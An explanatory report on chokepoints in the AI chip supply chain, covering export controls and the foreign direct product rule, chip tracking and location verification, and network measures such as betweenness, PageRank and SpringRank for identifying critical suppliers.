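# Chokepoints in the AI supply chain: which technologies can serve as governance levers

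## What is a chokepoint, and how is an AI chip made?

Advanced AI models run on specialised chips, and several steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one, two or three capable suppliers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the model it introduced in September 2026, on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to a post by Nvidia's chief executive that The Next Web reported in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia designs those chips in California but owns no factory that could make them, so it sends the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the finest parts of the circuits with machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells.

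A Dutch official who decides whether ASML may ship a machine therefore has some indirect influence over who can train a model like Astra. Governments have used dependencies of this kind for years, mostly by blocking sales to rivals. Some researchers want to use the same chokepoints for other purposes, such as counting chips to check that countries keep an agreement about AI. For either purpose, a supplier can serve as a lever only if it matters enough to the rest of the chain and a government can reach it with a law it can enforce. Some of the suppliers that would be hardest to replace are little-known companies that sell coatings and gases.

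### From a design file to a data center

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known kind. Economists call the suppliers of an input "upstream" and its buyers "downstream", so refined minerals lie at the far upstream end of AI and a deployed model at the downstream end. The main suppliers at each step are these, mostly as Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists them:

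| Step | Main suppliers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | US, Germany |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Huawei | US, China |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other manufacturing tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | US, Japan |
| Wafers and photoresists | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
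| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, US |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung | Taiwan, US, South Korea |
| Servers | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan, US |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista, Cisco, Marvell | US |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | US, China |

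An accelerator has billions of transistors, too many for engineers to place by hand, so work on one starts with electronic design automation (EDA) programs, which engineers use to draw the circuit, simulate it, check it for errors and prepare the physical layout. Changing programs is hard because, as Marciniak points out, the tools, the libraries of ready-made circuit blocks, the engineers' skills and the factory's specifications all have to work together, and a team that swaps one has to qualify the whole set again. Designers also license finished blocks from other firms. Arm, a British company, is the main licensor of processor cores, and its cores are used in the "Grace" processor, which is half of a Grace Blackwell unit.

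The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Another machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, etching tools cut the pattern into the film, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. According to OECD figures that Marciniak cites, the process has more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, uses as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

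According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips in 2024, with Samsung a distant second. (Foundries name each generation of their process by a length, such as 5 or 3 nanometres, but these numbers no longer describe any physical feature of the chip.) A new fabrication plant, or fab, costs billions of dollars and takes several years to build. AI chip production needs fewer than 20 plants, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Most are in Asia, although Nvidia and TSMC have begun making AI chips in Arizona.

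Lithography is the step that projects the patterns. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only supplier, and its page *Our products* describes the technology as "unique to ASML". Even on advanced chips, chipmakers still print many layers with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The plant also needs machines for depositing, etching, cleaning and inspecting, most of them American or Japanese, as well as spare parts and visiting service engineers. Production stops if any one class of machine is missing.

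The memory in an AI chip comes from different factories than the processor. A modern accelerator sits idle unless data arrives at an enormous rate, and ordinary memory chips, which are some way off on the circuit board, cannot deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking several memory chips and running wires vertically through the stack. SK Hynix was at first the only producer, and HBM has made it the largest maker of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers), ahead of Samsung. Nvidia buys from both companies and from Micron, according to its *2026 Annual Review* (2026). Large amounts of HBM are characteristic of AI chips, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists the memory among the features inspectors could use to recognise them.

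Memory and processors are built as separate pieces of silicon because they need very different manufacturing processes, according to the Stanford review. Yet moving a bit outside a chip takes several orders of magnitude more energy than keeping it inside, so designers want the two as close together as possible. Advanced packaging is the compromise. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin base with very dense wiring. Packaging used to be the cheap last step, but in an accelerator it now affects speed, power use and how many of the expensive parts end up in a working unit.

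Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the packages on boards and the boards in racks. At this stage the interconnect, the links that let many accelerators exchange data and work as one machine, matters as much as the chips. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs through its own NVLink technology and gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, roughly the average electricity use of 120 American homes. Longer-range networks connect the racks to each other. The supply chain also becomes harder to trace, because data-center equipment has many parts and their suppliers are spread over Asia, the United States and, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes, countries near the data centers, such as Mexico.

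Cloud companies are at the end of the supply chain, where they buy the racks and rent out the computing power. The largest now also design their own accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Microsoft's Maia line. This makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but it does much less to reduce their dependence on everything upstream of Nvidia. A second designer adds little resilience if it uses the same foundry, packaging lines and three memory makers as the first.

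### Nodes and edges

The AI supply chain looks more like a web than a line. ASML alone had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its customers include TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. An Nvidia accelerator therefore depends on ASML for both its processor and its memory. Samsung is involved in several steps, and Nvidia buys both wafers and memory from it.

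Researchers therefore speak of a supply network. A node is an actor or a technology, such as TSMC, South Korea or EUV lithography, depending on what the researcher wants to study. An edge is a link between two nodes, such as a sale, a patent citation or a required input. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) includes investments and partnerships as edges, so a lab and its financier can be linked even if no chip passes between them. These choices change the map considerably. For example, HBM has three sources on a map of firms but two on a map of countries, where South Korea accounts for most of the supply.

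No country controls the whole supply chain. American firms lead in chip design, software, cloud computing and many of the manufacturing tools, but they rely on Asia for fabrication, memory and assembly. Taiwan's foundries need foreign machines and customers, and Korean memory makers import equipment and chemicals. Marciniak calls this asymmetric interdependence, meaning that everyone depends on someone, but some could manage without their suppliers much longer than others.

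### Chokepoints and bottlenecks

A chokepoint is a step in a supply network that buyers cannot avoid and that one firm, country or small group controls. A large market share is not enough to create one. In Marciniak's account, buyers' ability to go elsewhere also depends on the cost of switching, the months or years it takes to qualify a new supplier, the size of their stockpiles and the time it takes to build new capacity. The input can be cheap. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of concentration in the AI supply chain, gives the example of gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and that China produces almost alone.

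A bottleneck is any step that currently limits output, or in plain terms, a shortage. Many writers use "bottleneck" and "chokepoint" interchangeably. For instance, *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) treats a firm's position between other firms as a sign of how much of a bottleneck it is, which is closer to the idea of a chokepoint. The distinction matters because adding capacity ends a shortage but may not end control over a step.

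The American power grid is probably the clearest case of a bottleneck that nobody can use as a chokepoint, because no dominant supplier is responsible for the delays in connecting to it. Akimitsu reports that a typical new generator waits about five years for permission to connect, with about 2,600 gigawatts of capacity waiting, and expects access to power to determine who can build new data centers. Shortages of switches, optical parts and cooling equipment can also leave a company with GPUs it cannot yet use, and the usual remedy is again to order more and wait.

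Unlike memory, electronic design automation (EDA) software will never be scarce, because an extra copy costs next to nothing. But three firms hold most of the market, and a government with authority over them can order them to stop serving a customer. How much that would hurt the customer depends on how good the alternatives are.

High-bandwidth memory is currently both scarce and made by only three suppliers, which makes it easy to misjudge. Chipmakers' shortage of memory in 2026 has kept prices high and drawn a lot of attention to those suppliers. More factories would bring prices down, but there would still be three suppliers.

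### Export controls

A governance lever is a chokepoint that some authority has both the legal power and the practical means to act on. Political scientists use the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of its hold on chokepoints to cut others off or gather information. The usual legal instrument is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

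The lists mostly describe goods by what they can do. Nvidia names four properties that count under the American rules for chips bound for China: total processing performance, performance density (roughly, performance relative to the chip's size), interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. The buyer matters too. A subsidiary in a third country faces the same licence requirement if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

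In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Broad American controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools date from October 2022. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs decides on export licences for ASML's machines, partly under European Union law and partly under national rules. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry regulates exports by firms such as Tokyo Electron. China's Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of gallium and other items.

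Taiwan and South Korea, where most advanced chips and memory are made, have export controls as well. Their chipmakers are also subject to US controls, because the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with US technology, and every advanced fab in the two countries uses American tools.

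## What can a government do with a chokepoint, and what makes one usable?

Governments used chokepoints in banking before they used them on AI chips, and the best-known theory of chokepoints grew out of banking and the internet. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has many connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs to save money, usually without considering foreign policy. But a government with authority over a hub can use it against countries that cannot do business without it.

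A government can exploit a hub in two ways. With the "chokepoint effect", it limits or penalises other people's use of the hub. With the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a central observer could watch everyone, it collects the information that passes through. Britain had both before the First World War. Its central place in trade, finance and insurance let military planners see where strategic goods were going, and they planned to use its near monopoly on communications to disrupt enemy economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

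To achieve either effect, a government needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and the laws and agencies to use it. Several governments meet both conditions for SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The United States could therefore obtain SWIFT's records and shut out other countries' banks only as long as its allies agreed. American agencies could demand data from American internet companies without asking any ally, but they had no legal power to make those companies disconnect a country.

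Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing, and chips differ from bank messages. A bank needs SWIFT for every payment, so exclusion hurts at once and SWIFT's records cover all its payments. A chipmaker buys a lithography machine once and can run it for years, though it will need parts and servicing. ASML knows who owns its machines but has no list of who buys the chips made on them, so officials must combine information from several suppliers. Licence applications help because they show who wants to buy what, and how much of it.

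### Four properties that come apart

Some technologies are easier to control than others, whatever the government's powers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is unusually easy to govern because it has four properties:

- It is detectable, since large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data center that draws a lot of power.
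- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain.

They rate data, algorithms, talent and trained models on the same scale, and only computing power scores high on all four properties. They believe that concentration strengthens the other three. Their assessment covers finished AI chips in data centers and does not necessarily apply to each input.

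An EUV machine is about the size of a bus. ASML sells a few dozen a year and sends its own staff to install and maintain them, so the Dutch government can find out where each one went and can stop the next delivery. But the machines print phone processors as readily as AI accelerators, so counting them gives only an upper limit on the number of AI chips.

High-bandwidth memory has exact specifications, and its three makers can refuse to sell to a buyer. But a stack of it is smaller than a postage stamp, and each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs contains eight. A cluster of 100,000 of these GPUs therefore contains 800,000 stacks, each sealed inside a product that another company sold. An inspector could easily count the stacks at the memory factory but would struggle to find them later.

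Design software is even harder to control. The vendor can refuse new licence keys, updates and technical support, but installed copies may go on working, and an illicit copy looks like any other file. The number of licences is also a poor measure of computing power, because a foundry can make millions of chips from one finished design. Concentration is the only property that the machine, the memory and the software all share.

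### How the foreign direct product rule works

Most of these suppliers are outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule is the main way in which Washington gets jurisdiction over them. Suppose a Chinese company orders an AI accelerator from a foundry in Taiwan, which will ship it straight to China. No American firm is a party to the sale. American law can still apply, in these steps:

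1. Officials look at how the foundry made the chip. The rule can apply if the chip is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software. It can also apply if the plant's essential equipment is itself a product of American technology, and one such machine is enough.
2. They look at the chip itself. The version of the rule written for AI covers chips above set performance levels.
3. They look at the destination and the buyer. The AI version covers China and a number of other countries, and companies with headquarters there. Other versions apply to buyers on the Entity List, which is BIS's register of restricted foreign organisations.
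4. If the chip meets all these tests, it falls under American export regulations, and the foundry needs a licence from BIS to ship it.
5. A foundry that ships without one risks fines and, much worse, the loss of American tools, parts and software.

The last step makes the rule work in practice. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, then one of its largest customers, and ended shipments to it that September.

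Even with a rule of this reach, the United States needs its allies' consent. The rule depends on American content, so a foreign toolmaker with enough incentive can try to design that content out. American officials cannot enter a Dutch or Taiwanese plant without the host's permission, and they rely on local customs officers and courts. Washington also has to consider what allies will tolerate. When BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Brackett (2026), in the Atlantic Council brief *Supply chain*, writes that the American controls depend partly on allies' willingness to adopt parallel restrictions, on enforcement and on the pace of Chinese alternatives.

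### Pax Silica

The United States has been trying to organise its partners through Pax Silica, an initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding declaration in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The Netherlands joined in June, as the news agency IANS reported in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU the same month.

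The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* cover much of the chip supply chain, but they commit to little. They agree that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each country to set its own. Most of the text is about investment, trusted suppliers and access to technology.

In November 2026 ten governments went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Japan and South Korea, which have major makers of chipmaking tools and memory, signed. The signatories listed in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) do not include the Netherlands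 or Taiwan, whose governments have authority over ASML and TSMC. For now, governments can use Pax Silica to coordinate, but national licensing offices still make the decisions that bind companies.

### Conditions, registries and location checks

A government can attach conditions to an export licence instead of just approving or refusing the sale. In early 2026, for example, the United States approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under conditions that included independent testing and a cap tied to sales in America. A licence could also limit who may use the chips and where they may go, and specify what the buyer must report.

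Conditions on a sale do little if nobody can check them afterward. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip registry would help. Each chip would get a unique identifier at the factory, and its owners would report every sale, move and disposal, much as nuclear operators account for their material. Because a registry only records where a chip is supposed to be, an inspector has to visit, or a server has to send the chip a signal, to check its actual location.

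In the signal method, called ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so the check can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away.

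Checking a chip's location by timing its replies works well for a chip that should be in Texas, but it is harder close to China. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a server in Taipei would need a reply in under 1.7 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Fuzhou, and real networks add further delay.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only location verification scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They favour pings backed by physical inspections, at a cost they call feasible but "non-trivial", and expect the system mostly to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. They also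 think advocates have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings. One weakness is that anyone who extracts the secret key from a chip can answer the pings from somewhere else.

Congress has been considering a requirement of this kind since May 2025. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the department choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits and pings. Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, when only surprise visits would stop an owner from moving chips out of sight. Advocates stress that the bill does not require a kill switch. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March.

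The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the tracking mandates, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In mid-November the bill was still not law. Negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and expected a final text in December.

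### Watching the factories

The same tools could support an international agreement, such as one limiting the size of training runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that inspectors should follow chips and the factories that make them rather than count on finding secret data centers. A country could hide a data center or spread a training run over many small ones, but chip production is much harder to spread out. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres.

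Inspectors would first use declarations, visits and factory records to count the existing chips, then use cameras or on-chip checks to make sure none went missing. Factory records help because the number of wafers a plant starts limits how many chips it can make. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors of the size Nvidia uses, so a plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month can make at most about 600,000 processors a month. That is enough for about 300,000 Blackwell GPUs, which contain two each.

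The argument has gaps. Monitoring a plant today doesn't show how many chips it sold last year, so inspectors would need an accurate initial count of the chips already sold. They would also need access to plants in China, which no American rule can provide. Scher and Thiergart suggest that export controls make the task easier by reducing the number of governments that have to take part. That is true while the controls hold, but they also give China a reason to build more plants of its own, and a government under sanctions may be reluctant to admit inspectors.

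Ideally inspectors would also know what the chips are doing, and here the technology is much less ready. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and sorted them by feasibility:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections, export controls, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Chip registries, software location checks, identity checks on cloud customers |
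| Needs research and development | Meters on the chip that count its calculations, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several governments approve, limits on networking that are built into chips |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mainly in the lower half. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carried them. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its calculations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

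A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have the chips in its possession. Ansari thinks a good laboratory could defeat the protections on individual chips but could hardly do so for thousands. He therefore recommends designs that leave evidence of tampering, which inspectors could find later. That seems more realistic than trying to make a chip nobody can break into.

Some obstacles are political. Countries that import chips are unlikely to accept an off-switch controlled by the few countries that make the chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could expose private or commercial data, and that control over computing power could concentrate power in governments or companies that abuse it. They suggest exempting small amounts of computing power from both.

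### A checklist

A technology fails as a lever if buyers have plenty of other suppliers, or if no government willing to use it has authority over the supplier. Other factors only make a lever more or less effective.

- Concentration: how many firms could supply a buyer who has been refused, and in how many countries are they?
- Jurisdiction: which government can give the supplier orders, under what law, and which other governments have to agree?
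- Observability: can officials count the item and find out who has it, both at the factory and after the sale?
- Time to replace: how long can the buyer manage on stocks and existing equipment, and how long would a substitute take?
- Cost of use: what do the supplier, its government and their allies lose, and how strongly does the measure push buyers to build their own alternative?

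## How do network measures pick out critical suppliers?

Officials can apply that checklist only to technologies they already know about. Nobody can examine every firm in the supply network, so researchers calculate a score for each node. The scores help narrow the search, but they depend heavily on what the researcher chose to include in the network. Most also treat every supplier alike, even though a chip firm needs both processors and memory but can buy the memory from any of three makers.

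### Choosing the nodes and edges

Most maps use one of four kinds of link: trade between countries, sales between firms, citations between patents, or technical requirements between products.

Trade between countries is the easiest to map because customs statistics cover nearly the whole world, and countries also write the export laws. But goods may enter a country only to be shipped on to another. *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) counts the Netherlands among the countries that keep the food trade network connected, and Dutch ports matter so much because they serve the rest of Europe. Customs categories are also broad. EUV scanners and etching tools share an international customs code, so a map built on that code cannot show that only one company makes EUV scanners while several make etching tools.

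Data on sales between firms are closer to what a licensing officer needs. Belgium, Ecuador and Hungary have tax records of sales between companies, but these cover only domestic sales. Commercial databases cover the world but mostly list large public companies. Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2026), in *Firm-level production networks*, compared the complete records of Ecuador and Hungary with FactSet, a leading commercial database, and found that missing data distorts several important properties of a network.

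The gaps are large for semiconductors. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* describes a map that a language model built by reading companies' own websites. The researchers compared it with S&P Capital IQ, another commercial database. Among the firms in both, the map had 1,692 supplier links and S&P had 3,031. Only 380 links appeared in both, fewer than one in ten of the 4,343 distinct links. That is still far more overlap than chance would produce, so both sources contain real information.

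Patent citations show which inventions build on which others, sometimes years before anyone has a product to sell. They leave out trade secrets, such as how a foundry keeps its defect rate down, and the owner of a much-cited patent may not be able to make anything. Citation counts are also biased by age, since a patent needs time to collect citations. Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2017), in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, measured this bias on 6.2 million American patents issued between 1926 and 2010. They split the patents into 40 equal groups by age and counted how many from each were in the top 0.5% by citations. Without bias, each group would have had about 780. The newest patents were badly underrepresented, and so were the oldest, perhaps because people tend to cite patents they can find electronically.

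They correct for this by adjusting each patent's score for its age, so that it is compared mainly with patents issued at about the same time. They tested the method on 112 patents that experts had picked as historically significant. For roughly the first ten years after a patent was issued, the adjusted scores were clearly better than the raw ones at finding these patents. This matters for AI hardware because many of the relevant inventions are recent.

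Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, describe problems with citations besides their age: patents cite more than they used to, companies cite strategically, and examiners differ in how they cite. They instead linked technologies by the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts, and these links had a larger measured effect on innovation than citation-based links.

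In a map of technical requirements, an edge between two products means that one is needed to make the other. The map can show a dependence that no sale or citation has recorded, but it doesn't show who can supply the product. Such maps used to be rare because specialists had to draw them by hand, one industry at a time.

### Five scores for nine firms

A small example shows how the scores work. Scanner maker A supplies foundry F. F and three memory makers supply chip firm N, which supplies three cloud providers. This network has nine firms and eight links, each running from seller to buyer.

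The simplest score is strength, the total weight of a node's links:

strength(*i*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*)

Here *w*(*i*, *j*) is the weight of the link between firms *i* and *j*, such as yearly sales in dollars, and the sum covers every firm *j* that deals with *i*. If each link has a weight of 1, N has a strength of 7, F has 2 and the others have 1. Strength measures the volume of business, so the maker of a cheap but essential input scores low. Counting links can also mislead. *Measuring the Input Rank in Global Supply Networks* (2020) reports that in American data for 2002, retail trade had the most kinds of supplier of any industry (296), because shops sell almost everything.

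Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

betweenness(*i*) = Σ *σ*(*s*, *t* | *i*) / *σ*(*s*, *t*)

The sum covers all pairs of other nodes *s* and *t*. The denominator is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, and the numerator is the number of those that pass through *i*. No two firms in the example have more than one path between them, so a firm's score is the number of pairs whose path passes through it. N lies between five firms upstream and three clouds, which gives 5 × 3 = 15. F lies between A and the four firms downstream of F, which gives 4. A and the memory makers score 0 because no firm on the map sells to them.

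Researchers usually interpret betweenness as control over traffic. This interpretation fits payment messages or grain ships, which pass through the nodes in the middle, better than it fits a scanner, which stays in the foundry and never reaches N or the clouds.

Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for links to nodes that are themselves well connected:

*x*(*i*) = (1/*λ*) Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*j*)

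Here *a*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if *i* and *j* have a link and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the constant that makes the equation hold for all nodes at once. *Mapping Industry 4.0 Technologies* (2021) uses this measure alongside strength on a map of technology terms, because strength covers only a node's direct connections. In a network where every link runs downstream, the equation gives every node a score of zero, so researchers often ignore the direction of the links. With direction ignored and N's score set to 1, F gets 0.43, the memory makers and clouds get 0.37, and A has the lowest score, 0.16.

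PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, also gives more credit for links from important nodes, but it can handle links that run one way:

*p*(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*n* + *d* Σ *p*(*j*)/*k*(*j*)

Each of the *n* nodes gets the same small base score plus a share of the score of every node *j* that points to it. Node *j* divides its score equally among the *k*(*j*) nodes it points to. Mariani and colleagues consider this equal division a good fit for patents, since a citation from a patent that cites hundreds of others should count for little. The constant *d* is usually 0.85.

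The researcher has to decide which way the links in a supply chain point. If sellers point to buyers, scores build up downstream, and A ties with the memory makers for the lowest score. If buyers point to their suppliers, A comes second with 2.49 times a cloud's score, behind N with 3.55 times and ahead of F and each memory maker with 1.75 times. A scores higher than F because A is F's only supplier and receives all the score F passes on. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) avoids the choice by ranking American industries in both directions.

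SpringRank is built to measure how far upstream a node sits. It comes from De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, who tested it on dominance among animals, university hiring and sports tournaments. They treat each link as a spring that relaxes when the seller sits exactly one level above the buyer, and choose the levels *s* that make the total energy *H* as small as possible:

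*H* = ½ Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) (*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*) − 1)²

Only differences between levels matter, so the clouds can be set to 0. That puts N at 1, F and the memory makers at 2, and A at 3. All the springs relax because the example has no loops. Two firms that sell equally to each other would end up on the same level.

| Firm | Strength | Betweenness | Eigenvector (no direction) | PageRank (buyers point to suppliers) | SpringRank |
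|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firm N | 7 | 15 | 1.00 | 3.55 | 1 |
| Foundry F | 2 | 4 | 0.43 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Scanner maker A | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 2.49 | 3 |
| Each memory maker | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Each cloud | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0 |

The scanner maker ranks first, second or last, depending on the column. Rankings in real data also vary by measure. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Google leads by betweenness, OpenAI by PageRank and TSMC by SpringRank.

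### Counting rivals without a network

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) needs only the market shares of the firms that sell one product:

HHI = Σ (share in percent)²

A market with a single seller scores 100² = 10,000. In the example, the scanner and foundry markets both score 10,000, and the memory market, with three equal makers, scores about 3,333. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu calculates 2,030 for design software, 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging, which correspond to about 4.9, 2.4 and 1.2 equal firms. The packaging score includes only TSMC's 90% share, squared, and the firms that share the remaining 10% could add at most 100 points.

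So the HHI separates A from a memory maker, which betweenness cannot do. But it doesn't measure whether anyone needs the product, so the only maker of a decorative badge for N's servers would also score 10,000.

The index depends on whether the researcher counts firms or countries. Akimitsu finds that the market for leading AI models scores about 500 by company and more than 5,000 by country. The index also depends on how shares are measured. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* uses each company's share of reported relationships and gets only about 540 for AI computing hardware, but predicts that shares of revenue would give a higher figure.

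### Where the map stops

Suppose the researcher adds a lens maker that supplies A, as the German company Zeiss supplies the optics for ASML's machines. N now lies between six upstream firms and three clouds, so its betweenness rises from 15 to 18. F now lies between two upstream firms and four downstream ones, so its score rises from 4 to 8. A now lies between the lens maker and five downstream firms, so its score rises from 0 to 5.

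A still makes the same machine for the same customer and still has no rival. The lens maker now scores 0, but its score would rise if the researcher added its glass supplier. Betweenness is always zero for the firms where the map ends, and in AI those are often the specialised suppliers that a government would most like to find.

Other measures err in the opposite direction. SpringRank puts the lens maker at the top, one level above A. PageRank, with buyers pointing to suppliers, gives it 3.12 times a cloud's score, more than A and almost as much as N. The lens maker may well deserve a high score, but any firm at the end of a chain with one firm at each step would get one, even if the map left out dozens of its rivals.

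Researchers who collect links automatically can hardly avoid this problem, since they have to start somewhere. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* began with searches for 36 organisations, mostly developers of large AI models, and followed the documents from there to thousands of others. The 15 organisations with the most links in the finished network were all on the starting list. The researchers warn that this skews their rankings. Someone who started from ASML and its suppliers would presumably get a different top 15.

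A simple check on a supplier ranking is to extend the map by another layer and recalculate the scores. If the ranking changes a lot, it reflects where the map stops more than the industry itself.

### Required and replaceable inputs

The second fault would remain even if the map were complete. Suppose A stops supplying. F can run its existing scanners for a while, but it can't add to or replace them, and eventually it stops making processors. N still has all the memory it needs but no processors to attach it to, so the clouds get no accelerators.

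If one of the three memory makers stops instead, N loses a third of its memory and can build two-thirds as many accelerators. The other two makers can add capacity over time, so N may recover completely. The two losses are very different, yet A and the memory maker both had a betweenness of 0 on the original map.

Standard measures such as PageRank and SpringRank treat N's four incoming links alike, so they give F and a memory maker identical scores. N needs separate inputs from F and the memory makers, but the memory makers can replace one another.

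Economists call production "Leontief" when it needs its inputs in fixed proportions. At the other extreme, any input can replace any other. *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (2026) models both extremes, first with every supplier's input indispensable and then with all of a firm's suppliers interchangeable. Making an AI chip requires a mix of replaceable and irreplaceable inputs, and economists measure the cases between the extremes with the elasticity of substitution.

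### Simulating a removal

A better way to find critical suppliers is to remove one from the map and calculate what the rest can still make. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, do this step by step:

1. Start from the normal flows of goods between producers.
2. Cut the output of the chosen supplier, and cut deliveries to all its customers by the same percentage.
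3. For each customer, work out what share of every required input still arrives, adding up all the suppliers of that input. The customer's output falls to the lowest of these shares.
4. Pass the shortage on to that firm's own customers, and repeat until nothing changes.

If the network has loops, the calculation can go on indefinitely, but it always converges. Elliott and Jackson prove that the result is the largest output possible as long as firms cannot find new suppliers or change how they share out a shortage.

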